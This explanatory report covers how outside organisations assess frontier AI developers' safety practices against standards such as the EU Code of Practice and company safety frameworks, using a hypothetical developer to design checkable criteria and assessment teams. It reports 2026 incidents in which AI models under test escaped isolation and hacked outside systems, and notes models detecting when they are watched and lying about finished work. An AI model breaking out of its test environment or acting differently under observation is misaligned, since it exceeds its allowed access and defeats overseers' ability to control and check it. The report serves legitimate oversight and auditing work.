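# Joint independent assessments of frontier AI developers against published safety standards

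## What a joint assessment is and how outside review works in late 2026

In a joint assessment, several independent organisations review one AI developer's safety practices, or one team reviews several developers' practices, against a published standard. These developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots, coding agents and other products. Outsiders have tested the models for some years. They began examining how the companies run their own tests, secure their systems and decide what to release more recently, and in late 2026 such reviews still depend mostly on the company's consent.

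A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The cutoff is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside review, sets it at one year behind the state of the art. Its definition includes companies that significantly extend an existing model as well as those that train one from scratch. A company that stops improving its models therefore no longer qualifies after about a year.

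Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A published standard is any public text that sets out what a developer must do, whether written by a government, a standards body, a group of companies or the developer itself. A safety framework can therefore serve as the standard, in which case the company is assessed against its own promises. A criterion is one checkable requirement drawn from a standard, together with the evidence that would show whether the developer meets it. An assessor is an outside organisation or person who examines the developer and states a conclusion.

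Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover verification and evaluation, which often go together. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. People in the field often say "evaluation" when they mean only a test of a model, so this report uses "model evaluation" for such a test.

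### One promise, five kinds of review

Suppose a frontier developer called Northmoor promises in its safety framework to take two precautions for any test in which a model tries to break into computers. Staff will confirm beforehand that the test machines have no route to the internet, and someone will watch the logs while the test runs.

Assessors of Northmoor's practices would ask for the records of its last thirty such tests. They would look in each record for who confirmed the isolation and when, interview the engineers, and perhaps sit in on a test. They might conclude that Northmoor kept its promise in 22 of the 30 cases. They might also conclude that the promise itself was too weak, if the standard they are using requires more.

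In a model evaluation, testers would instead give the model a series of tasks or scenarios and analyse what it does, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or whether it lies about having finished a job. The result bears on Northmoor's promise only indirectly. If the model hacks well, the sealed machine matters more, but the score wouldn't show whether anybody checked the seal. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation from one such part, and they point out that harm can come from a model the company never releases.

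Model evaluations also have problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the test setting. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them when the models believe nobody is watching. Assessors of practices still need these tests, which are among the best evidence available, but can't rely on them alone.

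An accounting firm that audits Northmoor checks whether the company's financial statements give a fair account under rules that the firm did not write and that also apply to comparable companies. AI safety assessors have no such rules. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what they include in their reports. Brundage and colleagues still use the word "audit" for the kind of review they want, as do politicians and the companies themselves, but the title "AI auditor" does not imply a settled method as an accountant's title would.

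A certification body would decide whether Northmoor's arrangements conform to a standard and, if they do, issue a certificate, usually for a fixed period. Buyers like certificates because they don't have to read a detailed report. But Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so fast that a sound conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. A certificate issued in March could describe a test set-up that Northmoor's engineers rebuilt in April. Assessors who write a report can state what they saw and when, and list the changes that would mean their conclusion is no longer valid.

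A government inspection differs from a joint assessment in what happens when Northmoor refuses to share its logs. An inspector with legal power to demand the logs may be able to penalise the company for withholding them. An assessor who is there by agreement can report the refusal, if the agreement allows that, or withdraw. Some reviews by officials are model evaluations done with the developer's consent, not inspections in this sense. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would examine new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, as The Star reported in *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). It gets the models through agreements with the three companies.

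Much of the outside assessment done in 2026 fell well short of the review of Northmoor's thirty tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give outsiders more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Assessors also have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, reduced the scope of its work, and ended up with four. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, lists 20 business days as the least that an independent evaluation often needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, attributed the rush to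 the companies having all the bargaining power. Some developers are widening access. Anthropic announced in September that it would take in embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff, and OpenAI has moved in the same direction.

### Three ways for a review to be joint

Several assessors may examine one developer. Checking Northmoor's promise about test machines requires someone who understands network security, and checking its rules on dangerous biology requires a biologist. Finding out whether managers overrule the safety team requires someone who can read board minutes and interview staff who may fear for their jobs. Few organisations employ all of these people, so Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting.

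A developer's critics may also trust three reviewers where they would not trust one. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing a given weakness. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). But if all three read the same folder of documents, and Northmoor chose what went into it, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that all three miss the weakness could be close to 30 percent. Whatever the benefit, Northmoor has to let more people see its secrets, its engineers have to answer the same question three times unless the reviewers coordinate, and the reviewers need a rule for what to publish when they disagree.

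A partial example of a joint assessment took place in 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, would work with Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of a security incident, and that the two would publish their terms of engagement along with their findings. Their reports appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The agreed subject was how the models behaved in that incident, which is much narrower than OpenAI's practices measured against a published standard.

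In the second arrangement, one team examines several developers, which makes their results comparable. If Northmoor confirmed isolation in 22 tests out of 30, it is hard to tell whether that is bad without knowing how its rivals did on the same question, counted in the same way. Brundage and colleagues add that assessors who see several companies can spot patterns and carry good methods from one to another, so that a developer a little behind the frontier learns what to prepare for. One drawback is that a single team holds the secrets of competitors. Its criteria must also fit companies that organise their work differently, and it may be tempted to keep only the bland ones that fit them all. The arrangement also increases dependence on a single reviewer, because anything the team tends to overlook will be missed at every company. METR has tried this form with four companies.

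The most ambitious version has several assessors examine several developers under shared criteria. It could offer both breadth and comparison, but it is the hardest to organise. Four assessors and six developers who negotiate in pairs need 24 access agreements. A common agreement needs only ten signatures, but all ten parties have to accept the same wording, and the most reluctant can delay the others. The results can also be hard to compare. If one team rates Northmoor and a stricter team rates its rival, the gap between the ratings may reflect the teams rather than the companies, so some of the assessors have to rate the same evidence to find out.

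All three forms cost more as assessors verify more of the company's claims themselves. If only some developers take part, the careful ones bear an expense that the others avoid, and the public is still exposed to risks from the companies nobody examined. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a reason to want wide participation. The argument is fair, but it leaves open how to get reluctant companies to join.

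### Why demand rose in 2026

In the summer of 2026 three frontier developers disclosed that models under test had reached real computer systems outside the test. On 21 July OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in three incidents. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet connection. On 5 August Meta disclosed that a model had hacked another company after an outside testing partner made an error, according to Reuters'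 *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). OpenAI reported further incidents in tests that outside evaluators had run, and by the end of September Anthropic's count had risen to four.

These were failures of company practice at least as much as failures of models. Anthropic said that measures such as checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Northmoor promises roughly the same measures. An assessor who asked for proof of isolation might well have found the open connection. It is much less clear that an assessor would have prevented the OpenAI case, where the models had no direct connection and got through by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Politicians also began to ask about company practices. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August, the US senator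 Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, anomaly detection and governance for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. The incidents also complicate the case for outside review, because some of the faulty test environments belonged to outside testers, and assessors who run powerful models need to meet the security standards they apply to others.

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Five of the executives signed for companies that develop frontier models: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella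 and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
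2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes whatever problems come up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the repairs happen.

The third layer is narrower than it appears. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. If Northmoor intended to check its test machines once a year, and did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended. The auditor needs a standard from outside the company to judge whether once a year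 is enough.

The accord contains no such standard. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard noted, and the signatories promised only to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord also creates no legal duty; Trump called it "morally binding". The White House also obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, some of which called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller observed at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

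The accord set no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Some states have gone further than the White House. Crowell & Moring point to safety audits in Illinois and a new Californian process for validating AI auditors.

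Each of the six companies could meet the December date by hiring its own auditor, with each auditor applying its own method to that company's internal standards. The six reviews might be useful to the companies' boards, but outsiders couldn't use them to work out which company is most careful, and no reviewer would have checked another's work.

### The order of the work

For Northmoor and a couple of its rivals, a joint assessment would run roughly like this.

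1. The organisers choose a published standard and turn it into criteria. Nobody can check "test safely", but anyone with the records can check "a named engineer confirmed isolation before each run".
2. They form a team with the skills that the criteria call for, and look into its members' financial and professional ties to the developers.
3. The team and the developers agree on access, confidentiality and the right to publish. They do this before the work begins, because Northmoor will be less willing to publish once it knows that the findings are bad.
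4. The assessors gather evidence from documents, logs, interviews and model evaluations, and judge whether they have enough of it to support a conclusion.
5. They rate each developer on each criterion and settle, or openly record, their disagreements.
6. Northmoor corrects the weaknesses they found, which is called remediation, with technical assistance if it lacks the expertise.
7. Some months later, assessors return for a follow-up review, to see whether Northmoor made the corrections and whether they work.

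In practice the steps overlap. If the assessors find at the fourth step that logs are missing, they have to renegotiate access with Northmoor. The company can decline unless a law compels it to hand over the logs.

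## Choosing the standard and turning it into checkable criteria

The choice of standard limits what assessors can conclude, whatever evidence they later see. If they assess Northmoor against its own safety framework, they can find promises it has broken, but not judge whether those promises were too weak. A standard written for many companies lets them compare Northmoor with its rivals, but it may contain nothing precise about sealed test machines.

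| Text | Who wrote it | Whom it covers | How specific it is | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Some exact deadlines, many words like "appropriate" | Final text of July 2025 |
| Safety frameworks | Each developer | That developer | Detailed on a few severe risks, looser elsewhere | Varies; Anthropic's is 3.4, of July 2026 |
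| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | International committees, by consensus | Any organisation; any organisation working with AI | Steps of risk management, few techniques | 2018 and 2023 editions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committees, by consensus | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Requirements for running the organisation's AI work | 2023 edition |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | Any organisation, voluntarily | Outcomes to aim for | 1.0, of 2023 |

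### What the texts contain

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means models at the frontier. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one voluntary way to meet those duties. Nine chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other experts. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. But the law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years. Organisers who adopt the Code would therefore do better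 to choose developers by their models' capabilities than by the computing power used to train them.

The chapter has ten commitments. A signatory adopts a safety framework, identifies and analyses the risks of each model, decides whether they are acceptable, and protects the model against misuse and theft. It reports on this work to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. It also assigns responsibility for risk to named levels of management, reports serious incidents and keeps records. Four risks are always in scope: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

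Parts of the chapter are exact enough to check as written. A company has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Elsewhere the drafters relied on "adequate" and "appropriate", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which is too vague for an assessor to check logs against. They had considered going further, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, meaning measurable targets, and the drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Assessors can start from it, but they have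 to write the measurable criteria themselves.

Safety frameworks are closer to what the companies actually do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 |
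| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of model evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks are harder to compare than the overlap in the table suggests. On biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerned whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's concerned additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's concerned significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. The frameworks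 also cover different risks. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and misalignment, so a team that held each company to its own framework would assess those two additional risks at Google DeepMind but not at Meta.

The general standards have the opposite weakness, in that a developer could do well on most of what they cover and still have no reliable way to keep a model inside its test environment. ISO 31000 covers managing risk of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. Both offer guidance rather than requirements, so a developer cannot, strictly, fail them. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that they concern an organisation's overall processes, of which risk management is only one component. The NIST AI Risk Management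 Framework groups its outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

### What frameworks and international standards lack

Ziosi and colleagues, from Oxford University and partner organisations, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards for managing risk. Marta Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. They used the 2025 versions, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

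They found much common ground between the frameworks and the general standards. In both, somebody is responsible for risk, and the organisation analyses risks against criteria it has set, acts on the results, and periodically updates its approach. The frameworks add elements that the general standards rarely or never contain, such as early warning signs that trigger deeper testing, third-party tests, and safeguards like staged release. Some frameworks also have channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address.

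The frameworks are weaker at explaining their reasoning. Most leave their definition of risk implicit and don't justify their thresholds. They also seldom explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. None of the five frameworks sets a threshold of that kind, and it isn't clear that anyone could credibly estimate such a number today. A company can still write down why it chose its thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues also note that most frameworks are unclear about, or don't address, whether the people responsible for risk have enough resources. Assessors could settle that question with a staff list and a budget.

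Under the international standards, developers should give these reasons, but most of the standards were written before general-purpose AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its framework with effective dates between February and May of this year. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two traditions. Until those standards exist, assessors can take the topics for their criteria from the Code and the frameworks, and use the ISO texts as a list of questions a developer should have answered, such as what risk remains after the safeguards are in place.

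### When the developer sets the bar

The strongest reason to use a developer's own framework is that it describes real teams, documents and decisions. Northmoor's engineers know what they promised, and the company can hardly complain that the standard is unfair. The drawback is that a developer can weaken a standard it writes itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under that policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.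 Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. In practice, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out. Second, government action had been slow. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as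 "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It adds in the new text that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Critics objected to Anthropic breaking its earlier commitments as much as to the new rules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, credited the company with announcing the change openly, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes later coordination harder, both among developers and with governments. In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it depends on the company making a "strong argument" for safety and the company can change the text at any time. *Responsible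 Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends revision in general, arguing that people should judge each change on its merits because a strong presumption against change makes companies afraid to admit mistakes.

That is a reasonable way to judge a policy, but it's less helpful to someone who has to use the policy as a standard. A reviewer in January 2026 could have asked whether Anthropic had released a model without the safeguards it required of itself, and a yes would have been a serious finding. By March, many of the new obligations were procedural, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic could have passed a review in both months, and a reader who saw only the results wouldn't learn that it had withdrawn its most demanding commitment in between.

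Some later changes made the policy stricter. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an independent trust that helps oversee the company can now request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers, and the company must disclose when it has made redactions. The policy also provides for a roughly annual third-party check of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this check excludes "substantive outcomes", where a self-written standard is weakest.

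Even an unchanged threshold can be disputed. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Yet the document describing its newest model, dated a day earlier, says that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The difference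 matters because Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model crosses this threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the trust asks for a review. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A common standard avoids some of this because no single developer can rewrite it. But its wording has to fit many companies, and its drafters are slow to reopen the text once they have agreed on it. The chairs of the Code suggested a review about every two years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

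The Code offers a sensible compromise by requiring each signatory to assess, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate for the risks and whether it has followed that framework. In a joint assessment, outside assessors could examine the same two questions. They would apply a core set of criteria from the Code to every developer, so that the results are comparable, and then check each company's own promises wherever they go further. Any developer that has not signed the Code can still agree to a review against it, but the assessors would report where it falls short as gaps, not broken commitments.

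### What makes a criterion usable

A criterion has to describe something an assessor can observe. Signatories of the Code promise to promote a healthy risk culture, which can't be observed directly. The Code lists some signs of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. An assessor can read the survey, see how many people answered, and, if one team's answers are worse than the rest, ask why. The survey doesn't prove that the culture is healthy, so the criterion should be about the survey and what managers did with it.

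A criterion should also be specific enough that two assessors with the same evidence give the same answer. "Northmoor gives outside testers adequate time" is too vague. A better version is "Outside testers had working access for at least 20 business days before their report was due", though assessors would still have to decide whether a day on which the system was down counts. The easiest way to find such ambiguities is to have two people separately apply the draft criteria to one old case before the review begins.

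A criterion should state the period it covers and the date by which the developer must have acted. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides an example. In February the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. It said it would judge the result in a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October it declared the goal complete. An outsider can check the dates and ask for the report, but Anthropic graded its own work, and the goal assumes that the developer runs a bounty programme like Anthropic's.

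That goal would need rewording before a team could put it to other developers. Assessors should describe functions and leave out titles and tools. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group and Microsoft a set of executive officers, so a criterion about "the responsible officer" would fit Anthropic but confuse the others. The criterion "A named person who does not also run research or product development oversees risk management" can apply to all three and is close to what the Code recommends.

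Criteria can be too precise. If a criterion names one technical method, a company with a better method fails it. The Code's security appendix avoids this problem by pairing each objective, such as preventing unnecessary access to model weights, with a listed way to achieve it, such as checking every six months who has access. A company may use another method that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution to the AI Office. Assessors can write their criteria in the same form and require developers to show that their alternatives work.

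### A worked example: external evaluation

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, had proposed much the same rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption after a four-week search.

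Under the surrounding provisions, evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reach their conclusions free from its control. They need suitable access, information and time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. The developer must not store or analyse their test data without permission. Its report to the AI Office must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to proceed.

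It helps to ask separately whether the developer's procedure would satisfy the requirement if everyone followed it (design), whether people followed it (practice), and whether the evaluation could have influenced anything (effect).

| | Question | Evidence | The developer fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Must outsiders evaluate every model for each systemic risk before release, with no exemptions beyond the Code's two? | The approved procedure and its date | There is no such rule, or staff may skip the step for other reasons, such as a tight schedule |
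| Design | Do the contract terms protect the evaluators' independence? | Contract templates, ownership and payment records | The developer can change the conclusions, or payment depends on the result |
| Practice | For each recent release and each risk, did outsiders evaluate the model or did an exemption apply? | Evaluators' reports; benchmark comparisons; the public call and replies to it | Any release lacks both for any risk |
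| Practice | Did the evaluators have at least 20 business days? | Access logs, and the evaluators' own records | They had less, and nobody recorded beforehand why less was enough |
| Practice | Could they test the version with the fewest safeguards where the risk called for it? | Model version numbers, request and refusal emails | The developer offered only the public version and gave no sound reason |
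| Practice | Did the developer leave their test data alone? | Logging settings, written permissions | It stored or analysed the data without permission |
| Effect | Did the findings reach the people who approved the release before they decided? | Dated reports, minutes, interviews | They approved the release first |
| Effect | Did those people respond to each serious finding? | Minutes, changes to safeguards, the report to the AI Office | There is no record of a response |

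Suppose Northmoor released three models in the past year, each with four risks to evaluate, for a total of twelve cases. Outsiders evaluated the model in nine. In two others, Northmoor says it found nobody qualified, after one public call that was open for 20 business days and another that was open for eight. It has no explanation for the last case. The assessors accept the 20-day search but reject the eight-day one, so Northmoor met the requirement in ten of the twelve cases.

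They would also read the long call before accepting it. If Northmoor offered four days of access and no payment, it is not surprising that nobody applied. The exemption gives a developer some reason to search badly, and a team that only counts days will miss that.

Six of the nine evaluations lasted at least 20 business days. A seventh was shorter but passes because the evaluators had agreed in writing beforehand that 12 days would be enough to repeat an earlier test. The other two fail. (SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model, described earlier, would need a very good explanation under this criterion.) In one of the nine, Northmoor's executives approved the release on a Tuesday and received the evaluators' report that Thursday, so the evaluation could not have changed their decision, although its design and most of its practice were fine.

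On the effect questions, the assessors can fail a developer only for deciding too early or leaving no trace of a response. A developer shouldn't fail because its evaluators found nothing wrong, and the Code doesn't oblige it to follow their advice. If the assessors believe that Northmoor considered a warning and wrongly dismissed it, they can say so as their own judgement of the risk, but not as a breach of Appendix 3.5. The fixed 20-day limit is also partly the assessors' choice, because the Code gives 20 days only as an example. For both reasons, they should publish the criteria and take the developers' comments on them before collecting any evidence.

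### When the standard changes or is silent

A standard may well change during a long review. The fairest rule is to judge each action by the version in force when the developer acted. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. Its new policy extended the limit to six months, which the evaluations would have met. Anthropic explained that the extra days had improved the tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work, which may well be right. An assessor should still record that the evaluations were late, that the delay was small, and that the company has since relaxed the rule.

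If the new version is stricter, assessors can report how the developer does against both versions, without counting it as a failure that the developer didn't meet the new one before the change. When reviewing several developers, they should keep the original criteria for all of them until the end and put anything new in a supplement. Otherwise a change in one company's framework would spoil the comparison. Developers who follow the Code must attach a version number, a date and an explanation of changes to each new framework, which makes versions easier to track. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what changed in the company's policy since the last report, including two revised thresholds.

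The requirements of some standards can change even when the text stays the same. Many duties in the Code refer to the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A test method that met this definition in January may no longer meet it by October. The team should therefore also fix a date for judging the state of the art, and list the methods it accepts as meeting it on that date.

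Issues that the standard doesn't seem to address are harder to deal with, but sometimes it covers them indirectly. The Code names four risks, but developers must also run a process to look for others, including risks to public health, critical infrastructure and democratic processes. If Northmoor overlooked an obvious danger outside the four, the assessors can examine whether it ran that process properly.

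Other gaps in the Code are real. It ties external evaluation to the full risk assessment that a developer must finish before putting a model on the market. Until then, Northmoor could use the model internally for months with only lighter tests of its own, even if the model was writing much of the company's code. The Code also doesn't require developers to confirm before each run that the test machine is cut off from the internet, the precaution at issue in several of this summer's incidents. The nearest provision covers sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out.

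In such a case, assessors can look for a criterion in another published text. For example, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A team could ask every developer whether it does something comparable. For test machines, the team could ask Northmoor's rivals whether they do what Northmoor has promised. Because those companies never accepted the borrowed criterion, their answers belong in a separate part of the report, with the source of the criterion and the reason for adding it. If no text covers the danger, the assessors should describe it in plain terms, with their evidence and how sure they are. If the danger is urgent, such as an open connection on a machine where a test is about to start, they should tell Northmoor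 the same day.

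## Forming an assessment team that is competent and independent

The criteria determine who the team needs. To check Northmoor's external evaluations, the team needs someone who can spot a contract clause that lets the company change the conclusions, someone who can work out from access logs how long the testers actually had access, and someone who can tell whether they received the right version of the model. A review against the whole Code needs more people.

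| Skill | Work at Northmoor | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Repeat some of the company's tests and judge whether they brought out the model's full abilities | Non-profit evaluators, government institutes, other developers |
| Biology and chemistry | Judge whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon | SecureBio, universities, government laboratories |
| Cybersecurity | Judge what a hacking score means for real networks | Security firms, government institutes |
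| Information security | Check who can copy the model weights and whether test machines are sealed; protect the team's own files | Security and certification firms |
| Organisational audit | Sample records, interview staff, trace a decision through the minutes | Accounting and certification firms |
| Law | Interpret the standard, draft the agreements, keep contact between competitors within antitrust law | Law firms, universities |

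Even an experienced evaluator covers only part of this list. METR, whose website lists 27 technical and six operations staff besides its leadership and policy staff, specialises in assessing whether developers could lose control of AI agents. The *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review covered what the companies' internal agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether monitoring would catch them. A review with that scope can't show whether a company's safeguards against biological misuse work.

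Assessors need information security partly to protect themselves, which makes it easy to overlook. Once they hold several developers' secrets, they become a target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and attackers later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### The candidates

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research understand how models behave and have already worked inside the companies. They have less experience of the routine parts of an audit, such as drawing a fair sample of records, which accounting and certification firms have done for decades. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai has an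 interest in arguing that accountants are needed, but the two groups do have different skills. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer an assessment that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, including new tests every quarter.

Government institutes can run some tests that no private assessor can. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none, and it can test in classified settings with experts from across government. Few assessors could better judge how much a model would help someone develop weapons. But CAISI's model tests don't show who at Northmoor made which decisions,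 or when.

Academics have specialist knowledge, and their salaries don't depend on the developer, though their laboratories may rely on its grants. They are often better suited to answering a defined question, such as whether a biological test is valid, than to spending weeks reading a company's meeting minutes.

### What rivals can learn about each other

Other frontier developers have excellent testers, but they also have an obvious conflict of interest when assessing a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025, using their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour. Each had the same access as any paying software developer, except that the other company relaxed some of its external safety filters. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, then published separate reports on 27 August.

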